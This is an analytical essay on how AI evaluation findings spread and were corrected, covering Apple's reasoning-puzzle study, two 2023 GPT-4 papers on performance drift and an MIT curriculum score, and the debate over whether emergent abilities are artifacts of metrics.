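Apple's team deserves some of the blame for the exaggerated coverage, although a writer at The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, blamed influencers and cleared the paper and its authors, while calling the title clickbait. The team chose the title *The Illusion of Thinking* and wrote of "fundamental limitations". It put the warning that its puzzles are a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks" in a section after the conclusion. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, also went beyond the measurements in a message to Marcus, who published it. Mirzadeh wrote that, judging by their written thoughts, the models' process "is not logical and intelligent". Reporters who wrote that the models don't reason were exaggerating an idea the team had already suggested.

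### Marcus's case against language models

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus fitted Apple's results into his argument, which he had been making since 1998, that neural networks cope well with material like their training data but break down outside it. Reasoning models were supposed to fix this, but Apple found that they still failed. Marcus pointed out that Claude was less than 80% accurate on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks and almost never solved it with eight, although a first-year student can write a program to solve it. He concluded that the chances of Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) "seem truly remote".

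Marcus's argument from eight disks to AGI assumes that a general intelligence must carry out long procedures without mistakes. He concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, but argues that we build computers precisely because people make such errors, and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. Anyone who would count a machine as generally intelligent for matching a person has no reason to accept this standard. Apple's paper can't settle the matter either, because it includes no human results. VentureBeat's reporter asked the authors about this and got no reply before publication.

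Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organisation METR disputed a different part of the argument, The Decoder reported, asking why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a tool for running code. A model with such a tool can solve the Hanoi puzzle. Marcus accepts that models can sometimes do this, and counts it as a victory for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. He and Chan therefore agree on much of what happens in the test. Rerunning the puzzles would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether a verdict on "AI" should cover the bare model or the whole product.

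The Guardian gave its version of Marcus's essay a headline about "billion-dollar AIs" that "break down over puzzles a child can do". The headline conflates small and large versions of the same puzzle. Marcus had written that a bright, patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice, and had advised beginners to start with a few disks. The models could also solve small towers, but they failed on larger ones that Marcus himself said defeat many adults.

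The technology writer M.G. Siegler noticed that the essay is milder than its headlines. Marcus expected language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least the next decade, and wrote that neural networks as a field were not dead. But more people saw the headlines than read that far. Marcus wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the newsletter version alone had more than 150,000 readers.

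In that second piece, Marcus grants some truth to nearly every objection but finds none compelling. He was right about output limits earlier than most. He agreed that the solution for 12 disks is too long for some models and that Apple should have dealt with this, but he also saw that the limit could not explain the failures at eight disks. Later evidence supports him on this, and it is also the best defence of the early coverage, because it shows that reporters who wrote that reasoning models broke down on puzzles they had room to solve were correct. An early article by 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, gave the right threshold of seven or eight disks. Ars Technica also compared the study with separate research in which most of the same models scored under 5% on new mathematical proofs, which gave its readers evidence beyond Apple's puzzles.

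However, the seven objections that Marcus answers do not include the impossible river crossings, the clearest fault in the study.

Some people on the other side examined the study no more closely. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes widely read notes on AI, discussed Marcus's article in a short blog post, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He thought that the study got "way more attention than it warranted" and that its title had attracted people who already considered language models overhyped. He may be right, but he had only skimmed the paper, and he attributed the failures to models that "run out of output tokens".

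### How a few trials became a refutation

In a small test, Opus and Lawsen asked models to write programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi. They called the test "preliminary" and gave no figures. VentureBeat reported that the change of format "eliminated the collapse entirely", although the models no longer had to list the moves.

9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called the comment a "detailed rebuttal" and reported that models such as Claude were already close to their output limits at eight disks, when they were in fact far below them. Lawsen had cited output in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", but in 9to5Mac's version it would stop "to save tokens". This small change favours the rebuttal because it makes the model sound aware of a token limit, which was the point in dispute.

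Descriptions of Lawsen became more impressive as the story spread. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* gives Lawsen's actual job, senior program associate in AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy. 9to5Mac called Lawsen "a researcher at Open Philanthropy", and by 16 June Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) was describing "a top boffin" who had shown Apple's paper to be faulty. A job title affects how much readers trust a few trials reported without figures, though it has no bearing on whether the arguments are right.

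Both longer articles did include reservations. VentureBeat wrote that it was not prepared to say Apple's researchers were wrong, and 9to5Mac said the new tests were preliminary and didn't let the models "off the hook". As with Apple's study, the overstatement began in the rebuttal itself. Opus and Lawsen claimed in their abstract to "demonstrate" that Apple's findings mainly reflected the design of the experiment. Several outlets repeated their closing line about distinguishing reasoning from typing.

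### "Anthropic fires back"

The first version of the comment credited Claude, which wrote most of the text, as "C. Opus, Anthropic". Some readers took this to mean that the comment was a reply to Apple from Anthropic, whose Claude model had done badly in Apple's study.

RCR Wireless, a telecoms news site, ran the story as Anthropic hitting back at its critic. AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* attributed every argument to the company and remarked that the response would be even more impressive if Claude had written it, which Claude largely had. Crediting Anthropic was a mistake that changed how the dispute looked, because a company has an interest in defending its product and access to its model that an outsider lacks. Lawsen had no inside information from Anthropic, only a few tests that anyone with an account could have run.

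Reporters could have avoided the error. On 13 June the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World suggested that C. Opus "may refer to Claude Opus", and VentureBeat and 9to5Mac identified Claude as a co-author.

### Lawsen's account

Lawsen wrote about the rebuttal in a post called *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. The Decoder quotes Lawsen calling the experience a "first real taste" of going viral and "kind of scary". In a passage reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Lawsen says the paper was intended as "obvious satire". Then a researcher in the field mentioned regularly having to review conference submissions of about the same quality, and Lawsen realised that readers had no way to tell the joke from a serious paper.

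In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called Lawsen's comment an "error-ridden joke" and likened it to the Sokal hoax, in which the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural-studies journal in 1996. Unlike Sokal's article, the comment contained a correct, proof-based objection about whether six pairs can cross a river in a three-seat boat, and Apple eventually acted on it. In a short thread, the blogger Kellogg called the comment a joke paper that also identified real problems in Apple's study.

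Lawsen's revision also makes it harder to explain the rebuttal as a joke. In it, Lawsen corrects the token arithmetic, maintains that the main conclusion is "unchanged" and recommends further experiments, which suggests that Lawsen had come to defend at least part of the argument seriously. According to a footnote, a human reader suggested the faulty token formula before publication, and Claude's draft had made a simpler assumption that was correct. Many critics had assumed that Claude hallucinated the formula. The revised version omits Claude's name because the site hosting the paper does not allow AI authors.

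### Which corrections arrived

RCR Wireless added a prominent note admitting that it had wrongly attributed the rebuttal to Anthropic and mentioning Lawsen's explanation that it was a joke. The editors kept the headline about Anthropic firing back, adding an asterisk, and the article still ends by describing a stand-off between a leader in reasoning models and a laggard. They did not address whether the rebuttal's arguments were right. The articles in 9to5Mac, VentureBeat and AI Central mention neither the joke nor the mistake in the arithmetic.

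Outlets that covered the story later could more easily include the rebuttals. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025), published on 17 June, reported directly under the headline that the paper had drawn several rebuttals. The Decoder covered both the criticism of Apple and Lawsen's admission in the same article. Someone who had read only the MacRumors story on 9 June would have had to come across one of these later articles by chance to learn about the rebuttals.

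Researchers were also slow to notice that Lawsen had described his comment as a joke. Days after he did so, the Economist Writing Every Day blog post *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (21 June 2025) quoted the abstract of a new paper that calls the comment "a compelling critique".

There are only a few signs that Apple's result was still circulating as a general finding in 2026. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025), a blog post updated in February 2026, lists "all models collapse at high complexity" among its main points, though Apple had tested only a handful of models from early 2025. In *About The illusion of thinking*, a 2026 discussion on the forum of the software company Eastgate, one participant had not read Apple's paper and instead recommended a blog post about the many replies to it, noting that a language model had written the post.

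## Two 2023 papers on GPT-4: a reported decline and a reported perfect score

Two papers posted in the summer of 2023 gave opposite impressions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched that March. The first, posted in June, reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from MIT's mathematics and computer science courses. The second, posted in July, seemed to show that GPT-4 had almost completely lost the ability to recognise a prime number. Within days, outsiders found that faults in the test or its scoring had produced each paper's most striking figures.

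### A test with only prime numbers

Many ChatGPT users already suspected that the product was getting worse. DailyAI reported that a single tweet on the subject drew 5.4 million views. According to a popular rumour, OpenAI was cutting quality to save money, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to provide hard evidence of a decline. The three researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a given number, such as 17,077, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In a personal blog post, *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2% Worse Now*, tercmd complained that people were quoting the 95.2-point difference as proof that GPT-4 was "getting dumber".

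Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found that all 500 numbers in the data were prime. They explained why this mattered in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter Normal Tech, then called AI Snake Oil.

The numbers 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 are prime, and 21, 27, 33, 39 and 49 are composite (not prime). A program that prints "prime" for every number gets five of the ten right, and so does one that always prints "composite". On a test containing only the five primes, the first program scores 100% and the second scores zero. If a company replaced the first program with the second, those scores would look like a complete loss of skill, although neither program can tell a prime from a composite.

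Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on composite numbers, which the original test had left out. They made 500 composites by multiplying pairs of primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the models could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task and mostly gave a default answer.

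In early August 2023 Chen and colleagues revised their paper to use both primes and composites, and the third version, from October, has 500 of each. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about a third of the original drop. The table compares these scores with three simple rules. (The March figure for composites assumes that GPT-4's March answers on the primes were the same in the first version of the paper as in the revised ones.)

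| Source of the answers | Primes only | Composites only | Equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version almost always answered "composite". The March version did much better, but a balanced test can still be easy. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Answering "composite" for numbers with those endings and "prime" for the rest would match GPT-4's March score. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit, but it would explain why the March version did well on these composites and badly on the ones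 Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen to rule out shortcuts.

The two teams also disagreed about whether the March version had actually tested the numbers for primality. Asked about 19,997, the model listed the primes up to its square root and stated that none of them divided it, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues gave this as an example of correct reasoning. They checked eight such answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model was only pretending to use the method, though they conceded that the line between using it and pretending to is unclear. The last-digit comparison favours their reading, because the balanced score requires very little division.

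### An ability lost or a habit changed

The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions averaged 638 characters in March but about four in June, just enough for a yes or no.

Another task in the October version of the paper shows more clearly how much this mattered. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, so defaulting to yes or no could not help. When the prompt asked for steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the June version again gave only a bare answer. When the prompt did not ask for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering without working, but it had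 stopped writing out the working that made the March version accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a change in behaviour rather than in capability. A company trains the underlying model once, over months and at great expense, then regularly adjusts how it answers through cheaper fine-tuning. They would therefore expect a model's abilities to stay largely the same while its habits change. In slides for an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that slightly different prompts were now needed to bring out the same capability. However, their critique does not give a prompt that restored the March scores. They showed that the study was not evidence of lost ability, but they did not show that GPT-4 had lost none. They also accepted that the distinction is little help to a user whose usual prompts have stopped working.

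### Code that failed because of its formatting

The first version of the paper also reported a steep decline in GPT-4's programming. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise, and sent each answer unaltered to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 26 of GPT-4's answers in March and only five in June.

The June version had begun to surround its code with marks that tell a chat window to display it as code. The judge ran these marks as part of the program, which made the program fail. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer model's attempt to be more helpful had counted against it. In the October version, Chen and colleagues also report results with the extra text removed. The judge then accepted 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers, a rise of 18 points instead of a fall of 42. With only 50 problems, some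 of that rise may be luck.

The original result did show a real problem. The prompt had asked for code only, and Chen and colleagues rightly point out that the extra marks can break any software that runs a model's output directly. But readers took this failure to follow a formatting instruction as a failure to write working programs.

In one task in the paper's October version, the same kind of artifact made the June version of GPT-4 look better. The models had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia through a harness built with LangChain, a popular toolkit. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the harness returned an error because the answer wasn't in the required format. Read as a measure of research ability, the scores would suggest that GPT-4 had become about thirty times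 better in three months.

The changes were small on tasks where format mattered less. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on US medical licensing exam questions and rose by about two points on visual puzzles.

### What the authors said they had found

Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the team was not suggesting OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining. The paper's title refers to behaviour, and its main term, "drift", covers changes in either direction.

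However, the first version also claimed that performance on some tasks had become "substantially worse over time". Futurism quoted that sentence and wrote of a "demonstrable worsening". Digital Trends' *Here’s why people think GPT-4 might be getting dumber over time* told readers that "we may finally have proof" of what users had been reporting. These stories broadened the study's claims, but the researchers' own wording had made that easier.

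The October version adds the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Some of the evidence has the same weakness as the code test. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June model began the bracketed answer with a capital letter. On three simple formatting instructions given one at a time, the two models differed by no more than four points. The June model did clearly worse on some pairs of instructions, with a drop of 24 points on one pair, which gives the claim some support. But the bracket test exaggerates the decline.

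### A perfect score on questions that lacked information

The June paper made GPT-4 look too strong. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,550 questions and solutions from 30 courses that count towards MIT degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They picked 288 questions without images as a test set. GPT-4 scored 90% when given only the questions. The score rose to 93% with worked examples in the prompt, 95% with an instruction to reason step by step, and 97% with a request to criticise its own answer. It reached 100% when the prompt also gave GPT-4 the role of an expert in the subject. GPT-4 marked all the answers itself by comparing them with the reference solutions.

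Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper on the morning of 16 June, the day after it appeared. They write that they doubted the method within an hour and the questions within two hours. They had published a critique by the next day.

The students found that at least ten of the 288 questions were unanswerable from the information given. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), a Chinese news report, describes several of them. One question asked for a comparison with an earlier problem that the test did not include. Another required access to a live computer terminal, which GPT-4 did not have. A third was a statement that asked nothing. The students also found 14 questions that were exact or near-exact copies of others in the set.

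If ten of the 288 questions have no answer that a model could work out, the highest score it can earn through ability alone is 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. Lucky guesses might add a few marks, but a model that scores 100% must have got the rest by something other than skill. In Apple's puzzle study, impossible river crossings lowered the scores because models were certain to fail them. The MIT questions still had reference solutions, written for classes that had the missing information, so a model could get credit if the solution leaked into the prompt or if the grader accepted an unsound answer. The students found signs that both had happened.

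### Leaked answers and repeated attempts

Putting worked examples in a prompt is an ordinary technique, and it is fair if the examples differ enough from the test question. Zhang and colleagues used a program to find the questions in their collection most similar to the test question, then added those questions and their solutions to the prompt. But the collection contained duplicates, and many questions were parts of the same exercise. When Chowdhuri and colleagues measured the overlap, they found that some examples were word for word the same as the test question, so the prompt gave GPT-4 the solution. They compared this to a student "who was fed the answers to a test right before taking it".

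The program also gave GPT-4 many chances. It asked GPT-4 to name three kinds of expert suited to each question, and for each role it worked through the same sequence:

1. GPT-4 answers the question without examples.
2. If GPT-4's own grading does not come back as correct, it tries again with three worked examples.
3. If that fails, it gets the examples again and an instruction to reason step by step.
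4. If that fails, it must look for problems in its answer and improve it.
5. If that fails, the prompt tells it that the answer was incorrect and asks for another.

GPT-4 could make up to 15 attempts per question. The grader needs to see the correct solution, as any human marker would. The mistake was using the grader's verdict to decide whether GPT-4 should try again, because each new attempt then revealed to the model, directly or indirectly, that its previous answer was wrong.

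About 16% of the test was multiple choice. On a question with four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one of 15 independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.75^15, or about 99%. Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts one unsound answer in ten, it has about a 79% chance of accepting at least one of 15. These figures overstate the effect because a model often repeats itself, so its attempts are not independent. But they show how the loop could get an answer to an unanswerable question marked correct.

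*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a later study, measured how much choosing among attempts helps. Researchers asked GPT-4 university questions, using eight differently worded prompts for each. The most common answer was right for 65.8% of the questions, but at least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1%. The researchers presented the higher figure as what a user could achieve if they knew enough to recognise the correct answer. A news item from the Swiss university EPFL, also titled *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), led with the claim that such systems answer "up to 85%" of questions correctly.

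The MIT program had another bug, which swapped two pieces of text in the first prompt of each sequence. It gave GPT-4 the exam question as a description of its role and the name of an expert as the question to answer. A perfect score from a program with this mistake should have prompted a closer look.

### How much GPT-4's own grading added

Chowdhuri and the other students asked GPT-4 the questions again, with no examples and only one attempt at each, and marked the answers by hand with help from volunteers with PhD-level expertise. In their early results, which covered 96 questions, about 58% of the answers were correct and about 32% were wrong. Each remaining answer was either mostly correct or given to an invalid question. The students warned that they had not finished checking the grades. Analytics India Magazine gives 62.5% for a run of this kind.

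Zhang and colleagues had reported 90% for GPT-4 without worked examples, self-criticism or expert roles, so leaked examples and repeated attempts do not explain why that figure is so much higher than the students' result. The most likely cause is the grading, since a model that misunderstands a topic may mark its own wrong answer as correct. If the 96 questions are typical of the whole test, GPT-4's lenient grading added at least 20 points, while all the prompting techniques together added ten. Critics focused mostly on the retry loop, but the more common practice of letting GPT-4 grade its own work probably inflated the score more.

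The paper's appendix contains another sign of generous marking. It reports a GPT-4 score of 79% on 879 question parts based on images, although the version OpenAI then offered to developers could read only text. Some may have been answerable from the wording alone, but it is hard to believe that four fifths were.

Iddo Drori, the senior author, had already defended some of these methods in slides from February 2023. Drori (2023) argued that models should get at least the same ways of learning as people, including worked examples and several attempts, and stated that this approach "solves the entire curriculum". Students do learn from examples and from correcting their mistakes, but in an exam no one tells them after each answer whether to try again. A score obtained with that kind of feedback is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could pass an exam.

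### The withdrawal and the MIT statement

Drori withdrew the paper on 24 June, nine days after posting it. The stated reason was that the team had not received permission to release the data or the model trained on it. The notice does not mention leaked answers, unanswerable questions or the grading. The original abstract, with its claim of a perfect score, is still on the same page.

In a public statement the same day, three of the co-authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, said that Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing of problems that needed correcting first (quoted in Wccftech, 2023). According to a summary in iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), Solar-Lezama later told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that Drori had assured him that MIT's instructors had given permission to use their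 course materials, but they had not.

The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," which went further than the evidence against the paper. The students had shown that the perfect score was unsound, but their partial regrading suggested that GPT-4 got most questions right at the first attempt. That would have been a remarkable finding in 2023 if the paper had reported it. 新智元 noted that Chowdhuri's criticism was mainly about method and did not rule out that a language model could pass MIT's courses.

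Much of the original claim is now true of newer models. MIT (2026) acknowledged in an August committee report that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments used in its classes. The committee found that AI can give credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", as quoted by Higher Ed Dive. According to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, these include mathematics and science problems, proofs and coding. The finding is the judgement of people who teach and study at MIT rather than a test score, and it concerns models three years newer than the one Drori's team tested.

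### Which correction travelled further

Critics could respond quickly to both papers because the researchers had released data and code. Chowdhuri and colleagues published their critique two days after the MIT paper appeared. Readers of AI Snake Oil (2023) were commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's critique of the drift paper by 19 July, while that paper was still going viral. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Chen and colleagues for making the experiments easy to reproduce.

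The original claims still spread before the correction did. The MIT paper got more than 500 retweets in a day, and on 17 June Asecuritysite's *GPT-4 Is The Perfect Student* (2023) warned that without new forms of assessment "we will get perfect answers every time". But within days news outlets were covering the correction. The Chinese report appeared on 19 June, Wccftech covered the professors' statement, and the *Chronicle* ran the story on 7 July under a headline about three students who disagreed with the study. In August a teacher's blog post, Krause's *No, an AI could not pass “freshman year” in college* (2023), accurately described the unsolvable questions and used them to cast doubt on a separate claim about essays written by GPT-4.

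Coverage of the drift correction was more mixed. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a newsletter item on the study, included Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, and Scientific American reported Zou's caution, though under a headline that began with "Yes". On 9 August, AIwire's *Is ChatGPT Getting Dumber?* (2023) still described the first draft's results, three weeks after the critique and about a week after Chen and colleagues had posted their revision with the balanced test.

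The MIT story was easier to correct than the story of GPT-4's decline. Students had found flaws in a paper with professors among its authors, the paper was withdrawn within nine days, and anyone can see why a perfect score on unanswerable questions is suspicious. Chen and colleagues had no reason to withdraw their paper, because its main finding, that the models' behaviour had changed, was right. To see what was wrong with the popular account of it, readers had to understand why a test on prime numbers needs composites too, and accept that GPT-4 could become less useful to them without losing any ability. Many users had also noticed changes themselves, so the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse confirmed what they already believed.

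## Sudden jumps in ability that depend on the metric

In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that some abilities are absent from small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. A team at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. The dispute continues, and each side has good evidence for some tasks, but each paper led to a verdict about language models in general.

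### Abilities absent from small models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measured size partly by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. On a test of short sums, such as adding two three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better.

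Such jumps were worrying because nobody had predicted them. A model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as models grow, so developers can forecast it from small models. But if abilities appear without warning, developers can't use that forecast to work out what the next model will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

Wei and colleagues cautioned that size was not the only cause, since on 14 tasks a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger models from other families did not. They also warned that exact-match scoring, which is all-or-nothing, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". In their tests on six tasks, small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best,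 because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly correct.

### "Teaching themselves skills"

TechTalks' *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models* (2022) quoted a prediction from an early version of Wei and colleagues' paper that more scaling "will likely endow" larger models with new emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues later softened the prediction to a question about whether more scaling could do so.

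The idea reached a much wider public in spring 2023, when Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* said below its headline that models had started to display "startling, unpredictable behaviors". The body of the article was more cautious, reporting that only about 5% of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, the collection behind many of the examples, had shown a breakthrough. One of the jumps, in guessing films from emojis, became more gradual when researchers made the question multiple choice.

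On 16 April the American television programme 60 Minutes told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". Its example was Google's Bard, which the programme said could translate Bengali without having been trained on it. Virtualization Review (2023) linked the broadcast to Wei and colleagues' paper. An open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments also warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

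60 Minutes and Wei and colleagues were describing different things. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes two uses of "emergence" in research on language models: sudden jumps on benchmarks as models grow, and skills that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Translating Bengali would be an example of the second. A model could pick up an untrained skill gradually, so evidence about sudden jumps cannot show whether it has one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a guide from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that no scientific definition of emergence has included models teaching themselves.

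### How steady progress can look like a jump

Twelve days after the broadcast, the Stanford team posted its reply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued as follows:

1. As models grow, they become steadily more likely to get each token right.
2. With all-or-nothing scoring, the chance of credit for an answer of L tokens is p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right. It stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.
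3. Small tests and widely spaced model sizes hide the start of the climb, so the chart shows a flat line and then a jump.

Suppose four models of increasing size do a sum with a five-digit answer and get each digit right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, independently of the other digits.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
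| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

Each model gets one more digit right than the model before it, but the first extra digit raises exact-match accuracy by three percentage points and the last raises it by 42. The chart shows a sudden gain, rather than the sudden collapse in Apple's study, because here p improves while the answer stays the same length.

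The smallest model in the table can occasionally solve the problem, but it would have about a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The gaps in size between models matter too. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their tests, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A chart could only connect those two sizes with a straight line, regardless of what happened between them.

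Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer can be a single token. A model gets the mark if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. If that probability rises from 29% to 31% while the most likely wrong option stays at 30%, the mark goes from zero to one. However, the benchmark's average score jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same model size. If the questions varied widely in difficulty, the average would still rise gradually.

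### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. Because the models and outputs were the same, the metric must explain the difference between these two results for GPT-3's arithmetic. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model solved more problems than chance would explain.

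Next they looked at published BIG-bench results. Of the 39 metrics in the collection, at most five showed any sign of emergence, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed by hand. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the results use those two metrics, because if most do, most jumps would appear under them anyway. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its scores had jumped under multiple-choice marking, they improved smoothly under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

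Chance may also have produced some of the jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by the team's count, with about 40 metrics and ten model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations in which to find one. (The paper says about a million, but its own numbers don't multiply to that.)

Finally, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that metrics created all the jumps in language models.

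### When only the whole answer is useful

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps disappear under softer metrics, but argued that people often care about exact matches. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful.

This is right for a user, because the model that solves 59% of the sums in the example above is far more useful than the one that solves 3%, even though it gets only two more digits right on average. But Wei and colleagues had claimed that the jump was both important and unpredictable, and Wei's argument supports only the first claim. Wei acknowledged this by saying that a smooth measure would be "very significant" if it could predict exact-match scores in advance, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

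CSET similarly points out that people devised the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps. Partial credit is easy to define for a sum, where you can count the correct digits, but not for a complicated task. CSET's example is an experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without, and nobody has an equivalent way to give those plans partial credit.

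### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei also showed that some jumps remain under softer scoring. On a task of transcribing the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the trend in the probability models assigned to the right answer changed sharply at a certain model size. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic made the same objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024): "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

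The most systematic evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size.

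On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option, and it stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The multiple-choice format is unlikely to be the reason, because scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks are harder.

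They also found a weakness in the Brier score. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores zero. A model that does no better than chance can therefore halve its score just by spreading its probability evenly. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from this effect.

This is good evidence that the metric doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The ability also wasn't limited to large models, since a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training. On MMLU, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, thanks to more training text and better filtering. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to this training data and this way of splitting text into tokens,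 so other developers cannot use it to tell when their own models are about to gain the ability.

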